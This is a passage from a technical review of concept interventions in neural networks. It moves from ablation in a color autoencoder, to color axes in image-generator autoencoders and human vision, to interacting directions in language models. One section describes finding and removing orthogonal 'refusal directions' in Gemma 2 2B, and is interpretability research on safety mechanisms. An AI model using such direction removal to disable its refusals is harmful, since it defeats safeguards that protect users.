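This has a length of about 5.02 and is about 6 degrees out of the hue plane. Dividing by the length gives (0.995, 0, −0.08, 0.06). Suppression then leaves (0, 0, −0.08, 0.06), a short vector that points toward black. Weight ablation removes the 5 first and leaves (0, 0, −0.4, 0.3), which has a length of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives

ẑ = (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6)

The decoder now receives the activation for black. The leftover gray component is ten times as long as in the intact network, but its direction is unchanged. Similarly, a cyan at (−5, 0, 0.4, 0.3) would become white. A pure gray has little or no hue component to remove, so the scaling hardly changes it.

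Fraser and Wielopolski also tried pruning, which deletes the two dimensions from the network. The errors were the same as for weight ablation because the network again scales whatever is left to length 1.

According to the paper, the changes in brightness come from the geometry of RGB space "rather than any bias in the intervention method." If you stand the RGB cube on its black corner with white at the top, red, green and blue are a third of the way up, and yellow, cyan and magenta are two thirds of the way up. Removing hue moves each color sideways to the central axis, so primaries become dark grays and secondaries become light grays.

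This explains the errors after suppression well, where the outputs seem to have had means close to 1/3 and 2/3. For weight ablation, it explains only the direction of the change. Moving red sideways to the axis gives a gray of 1/3, but the network output 0. The scaling caused the extra darkening. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors attribute unreliable results from weight ablation to the scaling, because it redistributes what is left.

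The predicted error for red was about 1/3 in the experiments that removed red alone. That prediction assumed that weight ablation would send a color in a random direction and produce a random output. Red's error in the hue-plane experiment was also about 1/3, but for a different reason. Under the same assumption, the error for the halfway hues would be 0.25, but their actual errors were between 0.156 and 0.189.

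### Removing red alone

In other experiments, the authors anchored red to the first latent dimension and removed only that dimension. These experiments test exclusivity, the property that a subspace carries its assigned concept and nothing else. The table shows the rise in error for selected colors in four cases:

| Color | Suppression, red anchor and vibrant penalty | Ablation, red anchor and vibrant penalty | Ablation, red anchor only | Ablation, red anchor and repulsion |
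|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.248 | 0.000 |
| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Light gray | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With attraction alone, ablating red's dimension damaged cyan about as much as red. The network had put red at one end of the axis and cyan at the other, so the dimension encoded something closer to what *Experiment 2.6* calls warmth. The selectivity score, R², was only 0.37, meaning that a power of each color's similarity to red accounted for 37% of the variation in error across colors.

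*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes this network as having a single anchor, but the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* also applies the penalty that draws vibrant colors into the first two dimensions. *Experiment 2.5.1* used only the red anchor, and cyan's error still rose by 0.25, so the vibrant penalty was not the cause.

Suppression left cyan unchanged, but this is not evidence of exclusivity. The formula in the main text of the paper subtracts the whole component along red's direction, whether it is positive or negative, and would have sent cyan close to the origin. The appendix instead gives the one-sided version, which sets the strength of the suppression according to

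α = max(0, ẑ · v)

The code in *Experiment 2.1*, which defines the intervention, does the same. Cyan's activation points almost directly away from red, so α is 0 and the suppression does nothing. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, the change in error was zero to nine decimal places for every hue in the table from lime to blue, including cyan. The intervention protects these colors by design, whatever else the dimension contained. Suppressing the hue plane zeroed both coordinates for every color, without this protection, so the survival of the grays there is real evidence.

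The same notebook also allows a direct test of the effect of length, because repulsion keeps the length at 1 and suppression does not. Repulsion rotated red's activation to 89 degrees from the anchor, so it removed nearly the same component as suppression. Red's error was exactly 1/3 after repulsion, the same as after weight ablation, and 0.284 after suppression. The predicted error after suppression was 0.25, the error for middle gray. The paper calls such predictions theoretical bounds, but the results fall on both sides of this one. Red's error after suppression was 0.234 with the red anchor alone and 0.213 in the network with repulsion.

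### Keeping other colors out of red's dimension

*Experiment 2.8* describes a first attempt to remove red without cyan, using a penalty that repels every color from the direction opposite red. The region opposite red emptied as intended, but many pinks, greens and grays moved into red's half of the space. Ablating the red dimension left black and white correct but made all the other grays much too bright. The highest error for any color was 0.74. This network had no vibrant penalty, and some of its gray information had ended up in the dimension meant for red.

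*Experiment 2.9* was the first to remove red cleanly. Its network had a fifth latent dimension, an extra hidden layer on each side, and a new label for desaturated colors, with a penalty that kept those colors out of the first two dimensions. The final version, *Experiment 2.9.1*, dropped that label and instead repelled every color from red's dimension. Ablation then raised red's error by 0.343 and left cyan's unchanged, and R² rose to 0.98.

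The final version still affected grays slightly. Light gray's error rose by 0.0025, which puts it about 13 levels out of 256 from the correct value in a typical channel. The paper's table doesn't include light gray, and would have shown the rise as 0.00 because it rounds to two decimal places.

In the network with only the red anchor, suppressing red raised black's error by 0.004, which left black about 17 levels too light. The paper's table rounds this increase to 0.00. In the network that also had the vibrant penalty, the same intervention raised black's error by only 0.00001. The vibrant penalty never acts on grays, so this difference is modest evidence that attracting vivid colors to a plane helps move grays out of it. However, the comparison includes only one network of each kind, and their training schedules differed slightly.

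### The best of sixty networks

All these figures, except those for the early single runs, come from networks the authors selected. From the 60 networks in each experiment, they shortlisted those that no other network beat on every criterion: selectivity, reconstruction error, and how well the network satisfied the concept penalties. They then chose the shortlisted network with the highest selectivity, which was also the highest of all 60.

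| Experiment | Intervention scored | R² of network shown | Mean R² of 60 networks | Lowest R² | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red anchor and vibrant penalty | Suppression | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Red anchor only | Suppression | 0.98 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.85 | 12 |
| Red anchor and repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Hue plane | Weight ablation | 0.91 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.62 | 12 |

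Suppressing red works reliably. Ablating red's dimension works well on average, but in at least one network the errors were almost unrelated to redness. A developer who could train many networks and test each one might not mind this, but one limited to a single training run should give more weight to the average and spread across networks than to the featured network.

For the hue plane, the R² score measures how closely the errors after ablation follow vibrancy raised to the power of 2.3. It does not directly measure the effect on grays. If ablation had added 0.05 to the error of every color, including grays, R² would be the same, because a constant shift does not affect a correlation. A low score could come from damage to grays or from uneven damage to vivid colors. Even perfect removal of chromatic information would not give an R² of 1, because equally vivid colors of different hues lose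 different amounts.

The spread in the scores therefore doesn't show how often the networks still reconstructed grays accurately after the removal. *Experiment 2.7.1* lists errors for individual grays only in the selected network. Listing the rise in error for black, middle gray and white in all 60 networks would show this without further training.

### The gray plane

Neither the paper nor the notebooks for the hue experiment report what happens when the third and fourth dimensions are removed and the first two are kept. They also include no control that removes a random plane. The published result shows only that the decoder can reproduce grays without the hue plane. The errors after the hue plane is suppressed suggest that vivid colors also depend partly on the gray plane, at least for their lightness. Removing the gray plane would test this directly.

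## Chromatic and achromatic axes in image models and human vision

Fraser and Wielopolski used a penalty to pull vivid colors into a plane. Nobody trained the much larger autoencoders in text-to-image models to represent hue in any particular place, but three recent studies found a light-dark axis and two chromatic axes in them. Human color vision has a similar layout. Experimenters have intervened on color and lightness one at a time in human vision and measured the effect on the other, which has not been done in the color autoencoder.

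### Why natural images favor these axes

The human retina has three types of cone cells for color vision. L cones respond most to long wavelengths, M cones to middle ones and S cones to short ones. A brighter light raises all three responses, and the sensitivities of L and M cones overlap heavily, so the three signals are strongly correlated. Sending them to the brain unchanged would repeat much of the same information. Decorrelation avoids this by rotating the axes until no two coordinates are correlated, as principal component analysis does.

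Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, worked out the decorrelated axes for 12 scenes of woodland, forest and swamp. They photographed each scene at 43 wavelengths and calculated how strongly each type of cone would respond at 196,608 points. They then took logarithms and subtracted the average for each image. Writing L, M and S for the results, the principal axes were almost exactly

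l = (L + M + S)/√3

α = (L + M − 2S)/√6

β = (L − M)/√2

The first axis, l, runs from dark to light. The other two are opponent axes, with α contrasting yellow with blue and β contrasting red with green. The spreads along l, α and β were in the ratio 47 : 9.8 : 1, so light-dark differences made up about 96 percent of the variance. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk had derived a similar arrangement in 1983, using model stimuli instead of natural images.

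The rotation guarantees that the axes are perpendicular and uncorrelated, but not that they are independent. When Ruderman and colleagues skipped the logarithms, they got nearly the same axes, but the spread along the yellow-blue axis grew in proportion to lightness. Dark points had little yellow or blue in them, so a point's lightness still helped predict its color. Taking logarithms largely removed this dependence at single points.

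Separating an image into luminance and color axes doesn't remove the dependence between them at edges. Johnson, Kingdom and Baker (2005), in *Spatiochromatic statistics of natural scenes*, split 80 natural images into luminance, red-green and blue-yellow versions. (Luminance measures the amount of light, weighting each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity to it.) Point by point, the correlations between the versions were close to zero. But when they applied filters that respond to edges and ignored the sign of each response, the average correlation was 0.42. The border of a red fruit against dark leaves, for example, is a change in both lightness and color.

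### Why an autoencoder might find them

Most text-to-image models generate a compressed version of an image, which the decoder of a variational autoencoder turns into a picture. The autoencoder's encoder outputs a mean and an amount of noise for each latent coordinate. Training adds that much noise to the mean before decoding, and a penalty discourages the encoder from making the noise too small.

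This can favor particular axes. Suppose the decoder is ten times as sensitive to one latent direction as to a perpendicular one. If the sensitive direction lies along a coordinate, the encoder can keep the noise low on that coordinate and high on the other. If it lies at 45 degrees between the two coordinates, both need low noise, which raises the penalty. Rolinek and colleagues argued in 2019 that training therefore tends to align the latent coordinates with the principal directions of the data. For natural images, those would be the light-dark and opponent axes.

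In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The noise penalty in image generators has a weight of only about one millionth, so its influence may be small. They also trained small autoencoders on natural images, with and without the noise. When the latent space had only three channels (a channel is one number at each position in the image), both types used one channel for brightness and two for opponent colors. Noise can't explain this split in the autoencoders trained without it.

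An earlier network, AlexNet, had also separated color from lightness without being trained to. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced this image classifier in 2012 and ran it on two graphics processors, with half of the first layer's filters on each. They reported that in every training run, the filters on one processor became mostly colorless and those on the other mostly colored. Dividing the network between processors encouraged the two halves to specialize, but not specifically by color.

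### Flat colors in image generators

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, studied the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They gave it single-color patches covering 12 hues, 6 saturations and 5 intensities. (They count 300 patches, although these numbers multiply to 360.) The encoder turns each patch into a 64 × 64 grid with four channels. Arias and colleagues averaged each channel over the grid to get four numbers per color.

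The principal components of these numbers accounted for 54.6, 31.7, 13.5 and 0.2 percent of the variance. The first component depended almost entirely on channels 1 and 2, and its correlation with the mean of the red, green and blue values was 0.72. The second and third depended mainly on channels 3 and 4, and the hues formed a circle in the plane of these two components.

Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, ran a similar analysis on the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a newer generator, using 400 solid colors. The first three components accounted for 100 percent of the variance, rounded to the nearest percent. Lightness varied along the first component. Hues formed a circle in the other two, with saturation increasing with distance from the center. They found the same organization in the autoencoders of three other generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

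These results are less surprising than they look. Principal components are always at right angles, so the right angles are not a finding. The color samples also have this layout before any network processes them. The colors for FLUX were spread evenly in HSV, so swapping the red, green and blue channels leaves the set of colors unchanged. By symmetry, the line of grays must be a principal axis of the raw RGB values, with about 73 percent of the variance. The two chromatic directions share the rest equally.

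The same analysis of the pixels would therefore produce a light-dark axis and a hue plane, and the light-dark axis would correlate perfectly with the mean of the three channels. The corresponding correlation in Stable Diffusion was only 0.72, so its encoder made the axis less aligned with brightness, if brightness is defined as that mean.

The figure of 100 percent implies that FLUX's encoder barely bends the three-dimensional set of colors. An encoder can bend this set so that it no longer fits in a three-dimensional subspace, as the color autoencoder does when it puts the colors on a sphere in four dimensions.

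### Steering color in FLUX

Pach and colleagues also used the three color coordinates to change the colors of generated images. FLUX starts from random noise and turns it into an image over 50 steps. At step 9, they shifted the color coordinates toward a target and left the rest of the latent activation unchanged. They then measured how far the color of the finished image was from the target. The table shows the average errors for plain surfaces, such as walls and sky, and for objects, such as a cow or a suitcase:

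| Images and method | Hue error | Saturation error | Lightness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surfaces, no color control | 88° | 50% | 22% |
| Plain surfaces, color named in the prompt | 24° | 36% | 13% |
| Plain surfaces, intervention | 8° | 22% | 8% |
| Objects, no color control | 86° | 59% | 21% |
| Objects, color named in the prompt | 30° | 43% | 14% |
| Objects, intervention on the object only | 14° | 37% | 6% |

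The intervention produced the requested color more accurately than naming it in the prompt, so these coordinates control color in practice. But each target specified hue, saturation and lightness together, and the errors are distances from that target. They don't measure how much lightness changes when only the hue is altered, though the small lightness errors suggest that this cross-effect is modest. Pach and colleagues show images in which they varied mainly hue, saturation or lightness, but they don't measure how much the other two properties changed.

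### A bicone has orthogonal axes and dependent coordinates

Pach and colleagues describe the colors in FLUX's latent space as forming a bicone, two cones joined at their bases. Black is at one tip and white at the other, with the grays along the axis between them and the most vivid colors around the widest part. If l is the lightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and R is the radius at the widest part, then the greatest possible distance from the axis is

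r_max = R(1 − |2l − 1|)

This is R at a lightness of 0.5, half of R at 0.75 and a tenth of R at 0.95.

The light-dark axis is perpendicular to the hue plane, but a color's position along the axis limits its position in the plane. A color with a lightness of 0.95 has to be close to the axis, and a color at a distance of 0.8R from the axis must have a lightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The coordinates can be uncorrelated and still dependent, as on the sphere of the color autoencoder.

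Most of this dependence comes from the colors themselves, since the RGB cube also narrows toward black and white. Any encoder that roughly preserves this shape will have dependent coordinates, even if it separates the axes well.

An intervention can therefore produce impossible colors. Suppose we change the lightness of a vivid red from 0.5 to 0.9 but keep its chromatic coordinates, which put it at a distance R from the axis. A real color with lightness 0.9 can be at most 0.2R from the axis, so the activation is at five times the maximum distance.

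HSL avoids this by measuring saturation as a share of the distance available:

s = r / r_max

With this definition, any hue, saturation and lightness can go together, but a given saturation no longer corresponds to a fixed distance from the lightness axis in latent space. A saturation of 50 percent is 0.5R from the axis at a lightness of 0.5, and only 0.25R from it at 0.75. In a bicone, coordinates along straight orthogonal axes cannot all vary freely.

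Pach and colleagues tried both kinds of coordinates. Applying the same straight-line shift to every position in an image could destroy texture when done late in generation. Making the change in HSL and converting back had little influence early on, when the activations are still mostly noise and average close to gray. Their final method blends the two approaches.

The bicone may also explain a pattern in their saturation errors. The average error on objects was 28 percent for fully saturated target colors of medium lightness, and 53 and 55 percent for light and dark ones. Because the targets are fully saturated, every error is a shortfall. The light and dark targets have a lightness near 0.75 or 0.25, where the bicone is half as wide. Halving their shortfalls gives about 27 and 28 percent of the full radius, nearly the same as for medium lightness.

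This calculation, which Pach and colleagues don't make, assumes that the lightness came out right. It suggests that the intervention fell short by a similar distance everywhere and that HSL made the shortfall look twice as large near black and white. The choice of targets alone doesn't explain the doubling, because without any color control the error was 73 percent in all three groups.

### Color and shape

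Flat patches contain no shape, so they can't be used to test whether color is independent of shape, which is a separate question from whether it is independent of lightness. Arias and colleagues ran a second experiment with 80 gray images of simple geometric patterns. They set some of the four channels to zero, decoded the rest, and compared the result with the original using the structural similarity index, which measures how well two images match in brightness, contrast and structure. They scaled the scores so that 0 percent is the similarity with every channel set to zero and 100 percent is the similarity with all four intact.

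| Channels kept | Similarity recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 1 and 2 | 90% |
| 3 and 4 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 98% |

(For channel 3, Arias and colleagues give 4.34 percent, but their own similarity values work out to 0.5.)

Channel 4, which helps to represent hue, recovered more than half of the similarity for images without color. But removing it from the full set lowered the similarity by only 10 percentage points, so the other channels also provide most of what it contributes. An experiment that only removed the chromatic channels would have shown a small cross-effect on shape and missed most of this overlap.

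The exact percentages deserve little weight, because even with all four channels the average similarity was only 0.49, where a perfect copy would score 1. Channel 3 alone also had a lower mean squared error (0.062) than all four channels together (0.072). The result for channel 4 is more convincing because it appeared for both coarse patterns (64 percent) and fine ones (47 percent).

Some spatial detail is expected in a chromatic channel. When Ruderman and colleagues decorrelated patches of 3 × 3 pixels, each of the 27 resulting axes was a spatial pattern that varied almost purely along the light-dark, yellow-blue or red-green direction. In such a code, the yellow-blue channels would carry yellow-blue patterns but stay constant across a gray image, whereas channel 4 also carries patterns from gray images.

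Santamaria and colleagues tested the autoencoders of five image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2), which have 4 to 32 channels, on natural images. They added a constant to one channel at every position and decoded the result to see how the image changed. Changing a single channel usually shifted the image toward a mixture of colors, and two channels could both turn it green. They had to combine channels to recover one brightness direction and two opponent directions.

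They also measured structure on gray copies of the images, using a score that ignored changes in overall brightness. Small shifts changed the colors but left the structure nearly intact. With large shifts, edges and textures began to change too.

Why would adding a constant affect edges at all? Suppose the decoder D were linear, so that

D(z + δ) = D(z) + D(δ)

where δ is the added constant. The second term would be the same for every image. Away from the borders it would be a nearly uniform tint, and edges would survive a shift of any size. The damage therefore shows that the decoder is nonlinear, and that its response to spatial detail depends on the average level of the channel.

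This damage can occur even if color and shape are in orthogonal subspaces. In a single channel with four positions, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) shifts the whole channel, while (1, −1, 1, −1) describes detail and averages to zero. Their dot product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so one channel can hold an overall tint and a spatial pattern in orthogonal directions, and the decoder can still combine them. Separating the colors of individual objects from shape is harder, because a red object on a green background has a color pattern with the same outline as the object.

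Santamaria and colleagues approximated each encoder with a matrix and calculated the image patterns that affect its output most. In all five autoencoders, these were mostly light-dark patterns and patterns in two opponent pairs of colors. The approximation was more accurate for some models than for others. When they fed the approximate encoder's output into the real decoder, the combination accounted for 67 to 68 percent of the response in the two FLUX autoencoders, 23 percent in SDXL and essentially none in Stable Diffusion 3. Those figures are for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which they used for the main result. The combination did much better on images of 64 × 64 pixels, accounting for at least 58 percent in every model, and similar color directions appeared.

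Santamaria and colleagues used the combined directions to steer generators toward colors given as numerical codes. On one set of colors, this raised FLUX's accuracy to 81 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method, but the earlier method did better on another set. They had to train a small network to choose the size of each shift, because the same shift changes some starting colors more than others. They also report that large shifts distort objects.

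### Tiring one axis of human color vision

Experimenters can make a subspace of someone's visual system temporarily less sensitive, though they can't delete it. In *Cardinal Directions of Color Space*, Krauskopf, Williams and Heeley (1982) did this through habituation. They asked observers to look for 30 seconds at a small disc of light whose color swung back and forth through white along one line in color space. They then measured the smallest change from white that the observer could detect in various directions. Between tests, the observer watched the swinging color for another five seconds to maintain the effect.

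After habituating to a reddish-greenish swing, the observers needed larger reddish and greenish changes to notice them, but their thresholds for yellowish and bluish changes were practically the same as before. Habituating to a yellowish-bluish swing raised the thresholds for yellowish and bluish changes and left those for reddish and greenish changes practically the same. Thresholds in the habituated direction rose by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.5, depending on the observer and the direction.

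Krauskopf and colleagues also used swings halfway between the two lines, to test whether habituation to any line would leave thresholds unchanged along the line at right angles to it. Thresholds rose in every direction. The researchers called the two original lines cardinal directions and concluded that partly separate pathways carry the signals along them.

Luminance was a third cardinal direction. A disc that changed only in luminance made luminance changes harder to detect, but had little or no effect on detecting reddish and greenish changes. A reddish-greenish disc of constant luminance likewise had little or no effect on detecting luminance changes. When the disc changed in both luminance and reddish-greenish color, all the thresholds rose. The detailed results come from only two observers.

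### What the right angle means in vision

The cardinal directions don't have to be at right angles in terms of cone responses. The standard model has three mechanisms, each of which adds and subtracts cone signals. Let L, M and S now be the changes in the three cone responses, in units that make them equal when a gray light gets brighter. With one simple choice of weights, the mechanisms compute

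luminance = L + M

red-green = L − M

blue-yellow = S − (L + M)/2

A light that changes only the S cones, (0, 0, 1), affects the blue-yellow mechanism and neither of the others. A gray light that gets brighter, (1, 1, 1), affects only the luminance mechanism, since 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0. These two changes are about 55 degrees apart, but neither affects the other's mechanism. As in the coin example, a change has no effect on a mechanism when it is at right angles to that mechanism's weights, even if it is not at right angles to other changes. *Higher order color mechanisms* (Eskew, 2009) likewise defines a color mechanism without requiring it to be orthogonal to others in any particular color space.

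### Evidence against strict independence

If there were only two independent color mechanisms, the largest rise in thresholds should stay at the first cardinal direction as the habituating direction turns toward the second, and then jump to the second. In *Higher Order Color Mechanisms* (1986), Krauskopf, Williams and colleagues reanalyzed the 1982 data and found that the peak instead followed the habituating direction closely, even between the cardinal directions. A new experiment, which used a sudden change of background color instead of a swing, gave the same result.

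They inferred that the visual system has additional mechanisms that combine the cardinal signals and respond best to intermediate colors, such as orange. These mechanisms would mean that the two chromatic axes are not fully independent. The reanalysis doesn't concern the separation of color from luminance.

Eskew's review covers more than 20 years of later experiments and finds no consensus. Researchers have interpreted most of the evidence as favoring additional mechanisms, but experiments that mask a color with visual noise give inconsistent results. Tests of whether people can tell two barely visible colors apart indicate only a few mechanisms. Eskew notes that all the studies that found additional mechanisms plotted their data in one type of color space, and all those that found none used another. A direction halfway between two axes in one space may not be halfway between them in the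 other, so the choice of coordinates can affect the conclusion.

Brain recordings also show overlap between color and luminance. Johnson and colleagues cite measurements from the macaque primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, where most cells that responded to color contrast also responded to luminance contrast. Such cells would suit natural scenes, where color and luminance often change at the same borders, and they could help distinguish an object's edge from a shadow, which mainly changes luminance.

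### Vivid colors look brighter

Luminance and perceived brightness are different quantities. In the Helmholtz-Kohlrausch effect, a vivid color looks brighter than a gray of the same luminance. *The Brightness of Colour* reports that the effect is stronger for red and blue than for yellow and green, and that activity in the primary visual cortex follows perceived brightness more closely than luminance. It proposes that the effect arises because people learn from experience that light of a vivid color tends to come from more reflective surfaces. *Luminosity thresholds of colored surfaces are determined by their upper-limit luminances* still calls the cause unclear.

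Changing only the saturation of a color, with its luminance held constant, therefore also changes how bright it looks. This is consistent with the habituation experiments, which measured the smallest visible changes around white, because chromatic and achromatic signals can be separate at that stage and combine later, when the visual system produces an impression of brightness.

Defining the light-dark axis as perceived brightness instead of luminance might restore independence, but common color spaces don't define it that way. *Pupil responses to colorfulness are selectively reduced in healthy older adults* notes that CIELAB doesn't correct for the effect, even though it was designed to match human perception. Santamaria and colleagues used CIELAB to find their brightness direction, so moving along their chromatic directions could still change how bright an image looks.

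No fixed correction for saturation would work for every image. Shimakura and Sakata (2019), in *Desaturation-Induced Brightness in Face Color Perception*, kept luminance constant and varied saturation. Uniform patches looked brighter as they became more saturated, but skin in images of faces looked less bright.

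## Whether orthogonal directions in language models act independently

In the color autoencoder, only a small decoder separates the latent activation from the output. In a language model, dozens of layers can follow an intervention, and each performs further computation on the altered activation. Removing one direction leaves every orthogonal component unchanged at that layer, but it may change them at the next.

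### How one unit can couple two directions

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so an activation x becomes x + f(x). If r and v are orthogonal directions, removing the component of x along v before the layer leaves r · x unchanged. But the layer now computes f from a different input, so r · f(x) can change.

A single unit is enough to cause this. Take an activation (a, b) that stores two yes-or-no concepts on perpendicular axes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The next layer has one unit, which computes

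h = max(0, a + b − 1)

and adds the result to both coordinates:

| Before the layer | h | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) |

Suppressing a in (1, 1) before the layer gives (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged. The second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 2, although the suppression removed only a. Suppressing b has the same effect on the first coordinate. But suppressing a in (1, 0) leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the cross-effect would not appear in a test that never combined the two concepts.

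A linear layer can also mix directions, but a later reader can often undo the mixing, as in the coin network. After the nonlinear unit, no linear reader can recover b exactly, because one that gets the first three rows right must read the second coordinate alone, which gives 2 instead of 1 in the last row.

### Orthogonal directions for the same behavior

Wollschläger and colleagues found that orthogonal directions in real language models can affect each other. They began with a direction v, the difference between a model's mean activations on requests it should refuse and on harmless ones. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction r, orthogonal to v, that also influences whether the model refuses. They removed each direction in turn and measured, at each layer, the cosine between the other direction and the activations at the last position of 128 prompts.

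Removing r from activations lowered their cosine with v in later layers, and removing v likewise lowered their cosine with r. Removing a component also shortens an activation, but that alone would increase the magnitude of its cosine with any direction orthogonal to the component, so it doesn't explain the drops.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the normal activation at some layer, and x₋ᵥ the activation at the same layer in a run that removes v at every layer. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

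cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v).

Exact equality is a demanding target, because of the shortening. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with the activation, removing it shortens the activation by about 5 percent and increases the cosine with r by about the same proportion, unless r's component shrinks too. In practice, the researchers penalize the differences. To the objective that makes r effective, they add the average over layers of

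(cos(x, r) − cos(x₋ᵥ, r))² + (cos(x, v) − cos(x₋ᵣ, v))².

They applied this penalty only to the first 90 percent of the layers, because it constrained the model too much closer to the output. The results varied widely between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the most effective one.

In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B, a direction found this way and v barely affected each other. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones, and found several that influenced the behavior more than random directions did. The later ones had weaker effects, either because the added constraints made the search harder or because the model has only a few mechanisms for this behavior. Removing several directions together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they work at least partly through different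 mechanisms.

Representational independence covers only how strongly the activations express the two directions. Suppose the unit in the earlier example wrote h to a third coordinate, so that (1, 1) became (1, 1, 1). Suppressing either a or b would leave the other at 1 but reduce h to 0, so any behavior that depends on h would still need both concepts.

Orthogonal directions chosen at random behave differently. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested vectors that make a model's text more formal, polite or positive. Adding a random orthogonal vector to one of them barely changed its effect. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in two models was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations. So orthogonality alone doesn't determine whether two directions interact.

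### Training features to overlap less

Miller and colleagues changed the angles themselves. If their sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as x̂ and fⱼ is the direction of feature j, training minimizes

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ (fⱼ · fₖ)², summed over all pairs of features.

The second part, the overlap penalty, can't reach zero because the dictionary has 65,536 features and the activations have only 2,304 dimensions. Each training step applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features to save computation. Miller and colleagues trained four versions, with λ between 0 and 0.0001, and kept the feature directions fixed after training.

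The upper limit on side effects mentioned earlier comes from a theorem that compares two outputs after a change of size δ to one feature: the output that a perfectly isolated change would produce, and the one the model produces. Averaged over all features, the expected squared mismatch is at most

½ ‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½ ‖A‖² δ² S

Here Z is the list of feature strengths, G is the table of dot products between features, and I is what G would be if all the features were orthogonal. A is the matrix that turns feature strengths into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. S is the sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over features. The first term is the interference that exists without any intervention, and the second is the interference that the intervention adds. Both are zero if the features are orthogonal.

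The Welch bound, a classical result that the paper cites, limits S to at least d/m − 1 for d features in m dimensions. That minimum is 27.4 for this dictionary, and random directions would give about 28.4. The penalty therefore can't make the features overlap much less, on average, than random directions do. It can only undo the extra overlap that features acquire in training, and the dictionary trained without the penalty did have the most overlap of the four.

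The theorem assumes a linear path from features to output scores, which excludes couplings like the one in the two-coordinate example. The experiments are more informative about independence, because 13 layers followed the sparse autoencoder. In the name swaps described earlier, the new name appeared in 74.9 percent of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2 percent without one. Accuracy on the math problems did not differ significantly.

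Other measurements are less clear. One score measures the share of the original answer that remains, in the same order, after the swap. It was 0.763 without a penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate penalties, and rose to 0.773 with the strictest. By this measure, the intermediate penalties made the interventions slightly less isolated. For animals, the replacement appeared in 93.4 percent of answers with the strictest penalty and 90.6 percent without one. For places, the figures were 56.4 and 60.0 percent, although Miller and colleagues note that answers often don't need to mention the place.

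The task is also an easy test of independence. The researchers acknowledge that changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so these swaps don't test concepts that the model has to combine.

The dictionary trained with the strictest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the one trained without a penalty. This may account for some of the improvement, because with fewer active features there are fewer to interfere with. The features were about equally easy to interpret in all four versions. Another language model matched descriptions of them to the right text 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Miller and colleagues don't report how the penalty affected the reconstruction error.

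Reducing overlap made the name swaps more reliable, but the two refusal directions still affected each other even when they were exactly orthogonal. Both results can hold because features can interfere in two ways. A component that reads one feature immediately picks up part of any feature that overlaps with it, and a later nonlinear unit can combine features even when they don't overlap. Directions that control the same behavior are more likely to feed the same nonlinear units than directions for a first name and a multiplication are.

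### Components that compensate for a removal

Later layers can also hide a dependence by compensating for a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with its output for an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted word, making up for part of the loss. Some layers that normally lower the predicted word's score also lowered it less. This compensation is surprising because the model was trained without randomly disabling parts of the network, a practice that would have favored backups.

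Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next word. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually partial, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

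Possibly 30 percent of it comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually reduces S to a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if a logit is 15, its direct effect changes by −0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Similar rescaling turned red into black in the color autoencoder.

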